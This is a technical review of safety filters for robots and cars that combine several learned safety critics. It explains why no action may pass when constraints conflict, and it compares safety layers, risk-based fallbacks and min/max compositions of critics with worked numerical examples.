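# When no action passes: infeasible and conflicting constraints in filters built on several learned safety critics

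## What safety critics and filters do, and how every action can be rejected

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls, usually a robot, a drone or a car. The controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a set of motor torques, and the filter either lets it through or executes a different one. The controller can be almost anything, such as a hand-designed control law, a neural network that has learned to finish a task quickly, or a person with a joystick. As Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) describe in *The Safety Filter*, this arrangement lets engineers build the filter without knowing the task, and lets the controller pursue the task without regard for safety because the filter stops the dangerous actions.

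Many recent filters evaluate a proposed action with a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how close the action will bring the machine to one hazard. A machine with several hazards to avoid can have several critics, and an action has to satisfy all of them. Sometimes no action does, but the filter still has to send something to the motors. What it should send depends a good deal on why no action passed.

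### The worst margin over time

Each hazard has a margin function m(s), which gives every state s of the system a number that is positive while the hazard is absent and negative once it has occurred. For collisions, the number is usually a distance. Everything below uses this sign convention, as do Hsu and colleagues. Some papers use the opposite one. In *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which trains a humanoid robot to keep clear of a person, positive numbers are violations, so converting its formulas to the convention used here requires flipping every sign and swapping minimum with maximum.

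The current margin is a poor guide to safety, because failure can become unavoidable well before anything has visibly gone wrong. A drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it has not hit anything yet. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that yanks an open bag of Skittles up by the bottom. For a moment no spill is visible, but slowing down or tilting the bag will no longer prevent one. A state is infeasible if at least one hazard will occur whatever the system does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls such situations "no-win scenarios" and defines a safety filter as the process that keeps an agent out of them.

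The filter therefore needs an estimate of future safety. A safety critic Q(s, a) estimates the worst future margin for one hazard if the system takes action a in state s and then does its best to avoid that hazard. The safety value V(s) is the highest critic score of any action in s. If V(s) is exact and negative, the state is infeasible. Zhang and colleagues work with peak harm, the largest violation along a trajectory. The lowest peak harm that the system can still achieve is the safety value with its sign reversed.

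Suppose a car is 5 metres short of a line it must not cross, and the margin is the distance left. If it brakes now, it stops 2 metres short. If it accelerates, a moment later it will be 1 metre short and moving so fast that even full braking leaves it 3 metres past the line. Braking scores 2 and accelerating scores −3. After the car accelerates to 1 metre short of the line, the margin is still +1, but the safety value is already −3.

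Nobody can try out every possible future to find these scores, so the usual methods rely on a recursion, the safety Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = min{ m(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The worst margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the worst margin still to come if the best next action is taken. For the car at 5 metres, accelerating scores min{5, −3} = −3. Each application of the equation carries the coming violation back one time step, so repeated application carries it back to the last state where braking would have helped.

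Taking the minimum sets this apart from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards. A trip with margins 3, 3, −1, 3 includes a crash, yet its sum is higher than that of a trip with margins 1, 1, 1, 1 (8 against 4). Its minimum is lower, at −1 against 1. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, justify taking a minimum over time on the grounds that one critical event stays in the score however well the rest goes. The best-known formal alternative, the constrained Markov decision process, uses a sum. It assigns a number to each violation and keeps the expected total under a limit. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that it therefore delivers safety only on average.

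### Learning the critic

For a small system with known dynamics, a computer can solve the Bellman equation on a grid of states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous ones. Beyond that limit, researchers use approximations such as neural networks. To train a network, they collect transitions (a state, an action and the next state), compute the right-hand side of the equation with the current network, and adjust the network so that its output moves towards the result. The underlying theory is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, so *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) calls such a network an "HJ safety critic".

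The training target is usually a slightly different equation, which Rao and colleagues credit to work by Fisac and others in 2019:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) m(s) + γ min{ m(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The discount factor γ is a number below 1, normally close to it. Discounting makes repeated updates converge to a single solution, which the undiscounted equation does not guarantee, but it also slightly changes what the score means. Suppose γ = 0.9, the present margin is 1, and an action leads to a permanent violation with margin −0.1. The discounted score is 0.1 − 0.09 = +0.01, which is positive even though the action leads straight to failure. With γ = 0.99, the score is about −0.09, which has the correct sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) argues that common discounted versions alter the exact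 meaning of the safety value. Its version multiplies each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time, which preserves every sign.

Much of the recent work starts from camera images instead of a list of positions and speeds. It uses a world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions. The model's encoder compresses each observation into a latent, a shorter list of numbers (544 of them in one simulation by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy), and the model then predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. Because it is hard to write a formula for a failure such as spilling sweets, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy also learn the margin function, by training a classifier on observations labelled safe or failed. The critic learns from sequences that the world model generates. They note that the robot will do its best to avoid failure in its own representation of the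 world. The safety assurance is therefore unreliable if that representation is wrong.

### Thresholds and the acceptable set

A filter with one critic lets a proposed action through if its score meets a threshold. Otherwise the filter executes a fallback action, commonly chosen in one of two ways. The filter can switch to the action with the highest critic score, or it can look for the acceptable action nearest to the proposed one, so that it changes the controller's output as little as possible. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, includes the second approach in its definition of an ideal filter. With several critics, the acceptable set contains the actions that every critic scores at or above its threshold in the current state.

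A threshold of 0 would be enough if the critics were exact. Learned critics make mistakes, so designers set the threshold above 0. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) argues that any fixed threshold is unreliable, because a learned critic errs more in situations that its training data hardly covered. Conformal calibration is a more principled way to choose the threshold. It uses held-out examples to set a threshold that bounds a chosen error rate on new examples of the same kind.

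*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a simple recipe for setting a filter's threshold. It uses a danger score, which is high for dangerous actions, whereas a critic's score is low for them. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold. Suppose an engineer has 99 hazards, which are actions known to lead to trouble and not used in training, and wants the filter to let through at most 2% of new hazards. The engineer scores all 99, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and computes 0.02 × (99 + 1) = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score.

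This works because a new hazard from the same source as the 99 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are ranked by score, leaving ties aside. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which has a 2 in 100 chance. In terms of critic scores, the threshold is the second-highest score among the 99 hazards, and a proposed action must score above it.

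The bound requires the old hazards and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Hazards from dry summer roads are therefore a poor guide to hazards on ice. For a 2% target, the recipe also needs at least 49 old hazards, and with fewer it can guarantee the bound only by refusing everything. The 2% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new hazards, so an unlucky set of 99 can give a higher rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), who used the method for driver warnings in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, add that failures can come in clusters. That hardly matters to one driver, who may face a single near-collision in a lifetime, but it could matter a lot to a company with a large fleet.

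The bound covers only missed hazards and does not limit how many safe actions the filter rejects, which is the more important gap for a filter with several critics. A filter that rejects every action would satisfy the bound because it misses no hazards. Mootz and colleagues note that a poorly trained classifier gets the same bound as a good one but typically rejects more safe actions. When several critics each have a threshold of this kind, each one can rule out different actions, and the calibration does not check that any action remains acceptable to all of them.

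### A car between a wall and a truck

Suppose a car has a wall ahead and a truck close behind. Each action is an acceleration a between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). In the current state, the front critic, for the wall, gives the score −0.5 − a, and the rear critic, for the truck, gives a + 0.2. Both thresholds are 0.

| Acceleration a | Front critic | Rear critic |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
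| −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.2 |

The front critic accepts every a up to −0.5, because the car has to brake at least that hard to avoid the wall. The rear critic accepts every a from −0.2 upwards, because the truck hits the car from behind if it brakes harder. No number is both at most −0.5 and at least −0.2, so the acceptable set is empty. The two scores also always add up to −0.3, so at least one is negative whatever the car does.

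### Three causes of an empty set

One possibility is that a single hazard has become unavoidable. If the car had approached the wall faster, the front critic's score might have been −1.5 − a. The best score, at full braking, would then be −0.5, and the car would hit the wall even if the truck weren't there. A filter that works properly should prevent the system from getting into such a state by its own actions, but outside forces can still put it there. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that is pushed so hard that it can no longer avoid a violation.

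By contrast, the car as first described can avoid either the wall or the truck, but not both, if its critics are right. Full braking earns 0.5 from the front critic, and full throttle earns 1.2 from the rear critic. The region where a system can avoid each hazard alone but not all of them together is called the leaky corner. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from the reachability literature and applies it to aircraft and drones that must stay apart, with safety values computed from known dynamics rather than learned. Each critic assumes a best effort against its own hazard, and these efforts may be incompatible, so separate critics can be too optimistic about the combination even when each is exact. A joint critic, trained on all hazards together, would at least be trained to estimate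 the right quantity.

The remaining possibility is that safe actions exist but the critics wrongly reject them. Suppose the true worst margin behind the car is a + 0.6, and the rear critic scores every action 0.4 too low. Then any acceleration from −0.6 to −0.5 avoids both the wall and the truck, but the filter rejects all of them. Overly cautious thresholds can have the same effect. If the rear critic is corrected but both thresholds are raised to 0.1, the front critic accepts nothing above −0.6 and the rear critic accepts nothing below −0.5, so again no action passes both.

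Such errors have many sources. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) traces them to the world model, whose mistaken predictions pass into the safety value and can make the filter overconfident or too conservative. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) traces them to the training data. If the data come only from a cautious safety policy, they rarely include the actions that a task controller proposes, so the critic scores those actions inaccurately. If an encoder gives a safe and a dangerous situation the same latent, no critic that relies on that latent can tell them apart.

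Apparent infeasibility means that the learned critics reject every action, whether or not the state is truly infeasible. With exact critics and thresholds of 0, apparent infeasibility would imply true infeasibility, since if every action had a negative score from some critic, some hazard would occur. This inference can fail with learned critics. Huriot and colleagues state that a negative learned value in their filter does not imply that failure is inevitable, both because the value is an approximation and because one latent can represent several true states.

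The filter cannot easily distinguish the three cases, because it sees only scores, and in each case no action passes the thresholds. Checking the critics one at a time can help. If one critic rejects every action, that suggests a single unavoidable hazard, and if each critic accepts some action, that suggests a leaky corner. But this check depends on the critics' own scores, and a faulty critic can produce either pattern. For example, the exact scores in the table could come from accurate critics, in which case a collision is certain, or from a rear critic that scores 0.4 too low, in which case braking at −0.55 would have avoided the collision.

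The usual fallback rule, which picks the acceptable action nearest to the proposed one, doesn't help either. Suppose the controller proposes a = 0. The nearest acceptable action is −0.5 with the front critic alone and 0 itself with the rear critic alone. With both critics, no action is acceptable, so there is no nearest one. A compromise between −0.5 and −0.2 fails too, because both critics reject every action strictly between those two values. Zhang and colleagues note that, for filters of this type in general, the projection onto the safe actions is undefined when there are none. Similarly, the guarantee that Hsu and colleagues prove for a perfect filter applies only where the set of safe actions is not empty.

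Wabersich and colleagues keep the system within the set of states where the filter's optimisation has a solution. This works well when the engineer knows that set exactly. It helps much less when a disturbance pushes the system out of the set, when the system reaches a corner where no action satisfies every critic and no separate critic can detect this in advance, or when the critics are wrong about where the set ends. Switching to the action with the highest score fails in the car example because the front critic scores full braking highest and the rear critic scores full throttle highest.

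## Early filters: one active constraint, or the least dangerous action

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers built several learned filters whose designs mostly avoid the dilemma of the car between the wall and the truck. Some assume that only one hazard matters at any moment. Others merge all hazards into one risk estimate, so some action always has the lowest risk. Both kinds of filter have an action to execute when none passes, but that action isn't always sensible.

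### Correcting for one constraint at a time

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, put a "safety layer" on top of a neural-network controller that was still learning its task. They wanted no violations at all, even during training. For each hazard, a small network learns how the margin responds to an action a over a single time step:

next margin ≈ m(s) + h(s)·a

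The network computes h(s) from the state as a list of numbers, one for each component of the action. The paper tracks quantities that must stay below a limit, and the margin is the distance left to that limit. This model is much weaker than a safety critic because it predicts only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues set the limits a little inside the real ones to leave time for braking.

The layer looks for the action nearest to the proposed one that keeps every predicted margin at zero or above. In general this takes an iterative solver. Dalal and colleagues replaced the solver with a formula by assuming that at most one constraint is active, meaning that at most one hazard determines the corrected action. For a proposed action a₀, the layer computes a multiplier for each hazard:

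λ = max{ 0, −(m + h·a₀) / (h·h) }

The multiplier is zero if the layer predicts no violation and otherwise grows with the size of the predicted violation. The layer picks the hazard with the largest multiplier and executes a₀ + λh, which brings that hazard's predicted margin to exactly zero. The other hazards do not affect the result.

Suppose a robot near the corner of a room can safely move at most 0.1 metres to the right and 0.1 metres forward, and the controller proposes 0.5 to the right and 0.3 forward. The multipliers are 0.4 and 0.2, so the layer cuts the rightward movement to 0.1 and leaves the forward movement at 0.3. The robot is still on course to hit the wall in front, although moving 0.1 in both directions would have satisfied both constraints.

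In the car example, no action satisfies both constraints, but the formula still returns one when the two critics' scores are used as the predicted margins. If the controller proposes a = 0, the front score is −0.5 and the rear score is 0.2, so the layer brakes at −0.5 and the truck hits the car. If the controller proposes full braking, only the rear score is negative, so the layer eases off to −0.2 and the car hits the wall. The layer chooses −0.5 for any proposal gentler than −0.35, where both scores are −0.15, and −0.2 for any harder one. If the controller then proposes the action the layer has just executed, and the scores have not changed, the layer switches to the other action, which leads to the other collision.

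Measuring the gap to the truck in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both m and h by 100, which makes the rear multiplier 100 times smaller. For a proposal of −0.4, this changes which collision the car has.

None of this contradicts the paper's proof, which assumes that an acceptable action exists and that at most one constraint is active. For borderline situations in real plants, Dalal and colleagues rely on a separate mechanism that halts the learning controller and switches to a conservative one. They also mention that learning a single model of the smaller of two margins would get around the one-constraint assumption.

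They tested the layer in simulation. In two tasks, the controller sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a jumping target without leaving a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it fires the thrusters of a spaceship in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. They first trained the models on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Over ten training runs of each task, the layer allowed no violations. The alternative of penalising the controller for going near the walls led to many violations at every penalty distance they tried.

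That record is impressive, but these tasks rarely produce a real conflict between constraints. A ball inside its limits can stop, which keeps it away from every wall. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners. The slack in the limits probably helps there, since the layer can correct for one wall and then the other.

Later safety layers handled several constraints in different ways. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of driving benchmarks, kept the formula and merged all the constraints into one, using a single cost signal. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) returned to a full solver, which could loosen the constraints, at a penalty, when no action satisfied them.

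*CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotor drones, places five constraints on a three-component torque. At most three independent constraints can determine the answer at once, so the layer tries every set of up to three, for a total of 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 candidates. If none works, it executes the controller's original action, limited only by what the motors can deliver. This protects the hardware from impossible commands, but the layer stops filtering when it has found no safe action, so a car with the same rule would carry out a proposal to drive at full throttle towards the wall.

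### Executing the action with the lowest risk

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) used a critic that predicts further ahead. It estimates the probability that the robot will fail at some later time if it takes a given action, and the filter rejects actions whose estimate is above a threshold. The critic learns where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulation or on a slower version of the task, and then protects the robot while the robot learns something harder.

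At each step the filter draws several candidate actions from the controller, discards those whose estimated probability of failure is above the threshold, and picks one of the rest. If none remain, it executes the candidate with the lowest estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but sacrificed reward for the rest of the episode.

This is a reasonable rule for one hazard, but an empty list of candidates is weak evidence that no action would pass. If 2% of the actions the controller might propose would pass, 50 random candidates will all fail about 36% of the time. The fallback is also limited to what the controller tends to propose. If every candidate is some degree of acceleration, the filter will execute the mildest acceleration, even if braking would be safe.

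Discounting can also make the filter intervene too late. A failure k steps away counts for only γᵏ, and the paper's defaults are γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. An action that makes a fall certain in seven steps therefore scores about 0.08 and passes. The filter intervenes only at six steps, when the score reaches about 0.12. If the robot needs more than six steps to recover, it is already in an infeasible state by then.

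The paper's safety proof excludes such states. It assumes that from every state in which the robot has not yet failed, some action can lead to another state in which it has not failed. In a deterministic system, this means the robot can always still avoid failure. The car 1 metre short of its line and going too fast to stop violates this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover the cases the fallback is meant to handle.

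In the experiments, a simulated agent crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits fell into the lava only 1% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, while one without the critic fell about three times as often. These figures do not separate falls that happened after the fallback action from falls the critic failed to predict.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a second controller, the recovery policy, whose only goal is to lower the estimated risk. If the risk of the task controller's action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The filter does not check whether the recovery action itself meets the threshold. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), a benchmark of such methods, writes the rule with two branches, the task action if its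 risk is within the limit and the recovery action otherwise. The system therefore behaves the same way whether or not a safe alternative exists.

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their method's ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in simulation, and 3 times higher on a surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. They also counted how many of the remaining violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. They tried a model-free version of that policy, which learns directly from the critic, and a model-based version, which plans ahead with a learned model of the robot's dynamics.

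| Task | Violations during recovery, model-free | Violations during recovery, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

Where the share is high, the critic usually raised an alarm but the robot failed anyway. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the alarm could be used to call a human supervisor, but they note that the count includes alarms that came too late. The figures therefore don't show whether the recovery policy missed a way to avoid failure or none was left. On the surgical robot, however, every violation happened while the critic still rated the task controller's action as acceptable.

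The task with the moving arm is the only one in the table with two clearly different hazards, toppling a block and colliding with the arm. It also has the lowest shares among the simulated tasks, so the critic missed more of the violations there. The cause could be either the second hazard or the arm's movement.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) keeps the highest-scoring action as the fallback but defines the score differently. The critic adds up small rewards for staying away from danger and a penalty for entering it, and the penalty grows during an episode to cancel the discounting. With an exact critic, states from which the system can stay safe have positive values, and states from which failure is unavoidable have negative values, however far off the failure is. Without the growing penalty, discounting would shrink the effect of distant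 failures on the score, and the filter could miss a fall seven steps away.

In practice, Sue and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to about 67 for a simulated car steering around an obstacle, and to 90 for a soft robotic limb. The car completed every test episode safely with the task controller that had trained alongside the filter, and with three of four other controllers. With the fourth, about 1% of episodes had a violation. The limb stayed within its 30-degree limit even though the simulator used for training was off by about 15 degrees. With thresholds that high, the filter can reject every action in safe states. They call the filter on the limb very conservative, and concede that deadlocks are possible when the task and safety conflict.

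### A multiplier that keeps growing

The filters from 2018 and 2020 do not distinguish states that no controller could keep safe from states that the current controller handles badly. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) tries to, using the multipliers that appear during training. It trains a controller under constraints and does not filter its actions afterwards, but the signal it produces would be useful to a filter.

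In this kind of training, a multiplier is the price that the controller pays for exceeding a cost limit. The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Earlier methods used one price for all states, so a controller could be reckless in some states and make up for it in others. Ma and colleagues trained a network that gives each state its own price λ(s), with an update that amounts to:

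λ(s) ← λ(s) + β (expected cost from s − limit)

Here β is a small step size, and the Lagrange multiplier cannot fall below zero. Suppose the limit is 10 and β is 0.01. If the controller can learn to bring the cost from a state down to 8, the multiplier rises at first and then falls. If no controller can get the cost below 12, every update adds at least 0.02 and the multiplier grows without bound. In theory, a multiplier of zero marks a state comfortably inside the feasible region, a positive finite multiplier marks the region's boundary, and an infinite one marks an infeasible state. Because training has to end, Ma and colleagues treated any value above 2 as infinite. They derived that cutoff from the relative sizes of the reward and cost gradients and call it heuristic.

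They illustrated the signal with one episode from each of two simulated navigation tasks. In one, moving blocks obstructed the robot and the multiplier rose above the cutoff. The robot turned round and waited, the blocks moved off, and the multiplier dropped to a finite value and later to zero. In the other, the robot was steering around fixed obstacles. Its expected cost was also over the limit, but the multiplier stayed finite.

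The cost critic alone could not separate these two situations, because it estimates the expected cost under the current controller. A high cost can mean that no controller could meet the limit from that state or that the current one is not yet good enough. The multiplier also depends on how training went, because it keeps rising only if the controller fails to bring the cost down. The cost estimates were too inaccurate to show which states lay on the boundary, where the cost should equal the limit.

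"Infeasible" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in this reference. The cost is a discounted sum, and the limit of 10 corresponds to dangerous actions in 10% of time steps. If the robot avoided every collision by waiting for the blocks to move, its "infeasible" state did not make a collision unavoidable.

Feasible Actor-Critic did well as a training method. It exceeded the 10% limit in 3 of 100 test episodes on one task and 8 of 100 on the other, while the three comparison methods exceeded it in between 47 and 77. It also collected less reward than any of them. The evidence for the infeasibility signal is much weaker, because it consists of two hand-picked episodes, which cannot show how often the signal is wrong. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the training oscillates. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a multiplier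 network amplifies these oscillations because updates generalise from one state to others. This is a concern for Feasible Actor-Critic because it infers infeasibility from the size of the multiplier.

### Which hazard to accept

Suppose a critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues covers both of the car's hazards with one number. At full throttle, the car hits the wall in two steps, and under full braking, the truck hits the car in three. With γ = 0.7, the risks are 0.49 and 0.34, so the filter brakes. It would also brake if the wall were a stack of empty cardboard boxes, because the number depends only on how likely and how soon a failure is. Thananjeyan and colleagues' critic has the same limitation, since a toppled block and a collision with the moving arm each count as one violation.

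If each hazard had its own multiplier, the sum of the two multipliers in the car example would rise by at least 0.3β with every update, because the two scores add up to −0.3 whatever the controller does. This growth would show that the constraints are incompatible, but someone would still have to decide which one to give up. Later filters build in that decision, for example by minimising peak harm or ranking the constraints in advance.

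## Combining critics by minimum or maximum

A filter should stop trying to avoid a hazard only if the hazards conflict, and with separate critics it has to judge this from several scores. The natural way to combine the scores is to take the lowest, because an action that avoids a wall but not a truck is still a bad action. Requiring every score to be at least 0 is equivalent to requiring the lowest to be at least 0. If the critics are exact, the lowest score never underestimates how safe an action is, but it can greatly overestimate it.

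### Three numbers in a fixed order

Let m(s) be the lowest of the margins m_i(s), so that it turns negative as soon as any hazard occurs. The joint critic Q(s, a) and the joint value V(s) are the critic and the safety value for this margin. They give the best that the system can really do against all the hazards together. If Q_i and V_i are the exact critics and values for the separate hazards, then

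V(s) ≤ max over a of min over i of Q_i(s, a) ≤ min over i of V_i(s)

An action's combined score is the lowest of its scores, and the middle number is the highest combined score of any action. The number on the right is the lowest separate value.

To prove the left-hand inequality, fix an action a and a plan p for everything the system does afterwards. Let J_i(a, p) be the worst margin for hazard i along the resulting trajectory. The worst joint margin is the lowest of these numbers, because it makes no difference whether one searches for the lowest margin hazard by hazard or moment by moment. No plan does better against hazard i than the best plan against hazard i, so J_i(a, p) ≤ Q_i(s, a). Therefore

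min over i of J_i(a, p) ≤ min over i of Q_i(s, a)

The right-hand side does not depend on p, so the inequality also holds for the plan that maximizes the left-hand side, whose maximum is Q(s, a). The joint critic therefore never scores an action above the lowest separate score, and maximizing each side over actions gives the result.

The right-hand inequality is quicker to prove. For any action a and any hazard i, the lowest score of a is at most Q_i(s, a), which is at most V_i(s) by definition. This holds for every hazard, so the lowest score of any action, including the one with the best combined score, is at most the lowest of the separate values V_i(s).

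The three numbers differ in how much the plan can vary between hazards. The joint value assumes one plan for all hazards. The best combined score assumes one next action for all hazards, followed by a separate plan for each. The lowest separate value assumes a separate plan for each hazard from the start, so even the next action can differ.

For the car between the wall and the truck, the best combined score is −0.15, at a = −0.35, where the two critics agree. The lowest separate value is 0.5, from the front critic at full braking. The separate values alone would therefore suggest that the state is safe, although the critics together prove that a collision is coming. The action with the best combined score is a compromise that both critics score as unsafe, so the car hits both the wall and the truck, though each collision is slightly less severe than it might have been.

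The chosen action also depends on the units of the critics' scores, as it does in Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. Multiplying the rear critic's scores by 10 moves the action with the best combined score to about a = −0.23, so the braking is gentler and the impact with the wall is harder.

*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding inequality for a system that has to reach a goal and avoid a hazard. It adds that the joint value is strictly lower when no single sequence of actions does both.

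The order still holds under discounting if all the critics use the same γ, because lowering a margin never raises a discounted score. This gives a useful check on learned critics, since if a joint critic scores an action higher than one of the separate critics does, at least one of the two is wrong.

### A corridor that forks

In the car example, the scores of the current actions reveal the conflict, but they may not when the conflict lies further ahead. Suppose a robot stands at the entrance to a forked corridor that is too narrow to turn round in. The left branch contains hazard 2 and the right branch contains hazard 1. In the corridor, both margins are 1 until the robot runs into a hazard, when that hazard's margin drops to −1. The robot can also take a detour, which passes both hazards with a margin of 0.2.

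| Action at the entrance | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Lower score | Joint critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the corridor | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Take the detour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Critic 1 gives entering a score of 1 because the robot can turn left later and avoid hazard 1. Critic 2 gives it the same score because the robot can turn right. Both scores are exact, but they assume different turns, and the robot can make only one. The joint value at the entrance is 0.2, but the best combined score is 1.

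The filter therefore lets the robot in. At the fork, critic 2 rejects the left branch and critic 1 rejects the right one, so the acceptable set is empty. This time the filter is correct to reject both branches, but it does so one step too late. The robot is now in a leaky corner, since each separate value is still 1. Choi and colleagues found such a corner with three aircraft that are safe only in pairs.

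A stricter threshold of 0.5 would make matters worse, because the filter would reject the detour and accept only the corridor. A fallback rule that picks the action with the best combined score would also choose the corridor.

No other formula can do better than the minimum if it uses only the separate scores at the current state. Suppose the corridor had a third branch without any hazard. Every separate score at the entrance would stay the same, but entering would now be safe, so the joint score would be 1 instead of −1. No formula can return both values from the same separate scores.

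What does help is looking further ahead. By the safety Bellman equation, Q_i(s, a) = min{ m_i(s), V_i(s′) } for each exact separate critic. The best combined score is therefore equal to

min{ m(s), max over a of min over i of V_i(s′) }

This is one joint Bellman update, applied to the lowest separate value. A second update accounts for one more step and, in the corridor, lowers the value at the entrance from 1 to the correct 0.2. If the fork were 50 steps from the entrance, correcting the value there would take 51 updates. In a system with finitely many states, repeating the update until nothing changes gives the joint value everywhere. Training a joint critic on the lower of the two margins is meant to give the same result, but it requires learning about all the hazards at once.

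### When failure requires every hazard at once

Some failures happen only if several conditions hold together. For example, a ship with two generators loses power only when both are off. The joint margin is then the highest of the separate margins, so the natural way to combine the critics is to take the highest score.

The maximum errs in the opposite direction. At every moment, the highest margin is at least m_i, so along any plan the worst joint margin is at least the worst margin for hazard i. Taking the best plan on both sides gives V(s) ≥ V_i(s) for every i, and so

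V(s) ≥ max over i of V_i(s)

There is no separate middle number here, because two maxima can change places. The best action's highest score is simply the highest separate value.

Suppose each generator has to stop for a day's service this week. Neither stop can be avoided, so both values are −1, and so is their maximum. A filter that took the maximum would report an unavoidable blackout, but the crew can service the generators on different days so that the ship never loses power. Taking the maximum can therefore make a solvable situation appear unsolvable, even when the critics are exact.

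The error comes from losing timing information, as Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) explain in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*. They compute safety values from known dynamics on a grid. In one example, a car drives at constant speed and can only steer. It hits a square obstacle only if its x- and y-coordinates are both within the obstacle's range at the same time. Instead of solving for x, y and heading together, Chen and colleagues solve once for x and heading and once for y and heading.

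Taking the maximum is exact for deciding whether the car can avoid being inside the square at one fixed moment, because the car only has to keep one coordinate out of range and can pick whichever is easier. The maximum is no longer exact when the car has to stay out of the square throughout a period. The car's x-coordinate might be in range early on and its y-coordinate later without the car ever entering the square, as happens when a car drives past an obstacle.

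Splitting the problem makes it faster to solve. With 251 grid points per dimension, the full problem has about 15.8 million points, while the two smaller ones have about 63,000 each. The full computation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues found the results indistinguishable at the fixed moment they tested.

To cover a whole period, they suggest solving for each moment separately and treating a state as dangerous if it is dangerous for at least one moment. This method never flags a safe state. They also say it finds every dangerous state, provided that at each moment failure is certain from some states, but that condition is too weak to guarantee this.

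Suppose a driver can vary a cart's forward speed between 1 and 2 metres per second, and a forbidden strip 10 centimetres wide lies 5 metres ahead. The cart must cross the strip within ten seconds, but the driver can change when it crosses. Because there is no single moment when the cart is certain to be on the strip, the method misses the danger. Adding a forbidden region 100 metres away that the cart can never leave satisfies the condition but changes nothing for this cart.

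### What a smooth minimum changes

The minimum has a kink wherever the hazard with the lowest score changes. These kinks complicate filters based on a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive in safe states. Such a filter limits how fast h may fall, with a tighter limit as h approaches zero. To enforce this limit, the filter needs the slope of h, which doesn't exist at a kink.

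Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, use a smooth approximation, for systems with known dynamics and hand-written functions h₁ to h_N:

smooth minimum = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_N) )

The lowest h_i contributes the largest term, which dominates more as κ increases. The result lies below the true minimum by at most (ln N)/κ. With two hazards and κ = 10, this bound is about 0.07.

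The smooth maximum has the same form without the minus signs, and it lies above the true maximum by up to the same amount. It can therefore rate an unsafe state as safe, so Molnar and Ames subtract a buffer. In their example, a rectangular robot must get around a rectangular obstacle by staying to the left of it, to the right of it, above it or below it. With four conditions and κ = 2, the buffer would be (ln 4)/2, or about 0.69. Since only two conditions meet at any corner of the obstacle, they used (ln 2)/2, about 0.35, and the safe region then followed the corners closely. When they used the exact maximum instead, the robot's velocity command jumped at the corner, which real motors may have difficulty following.

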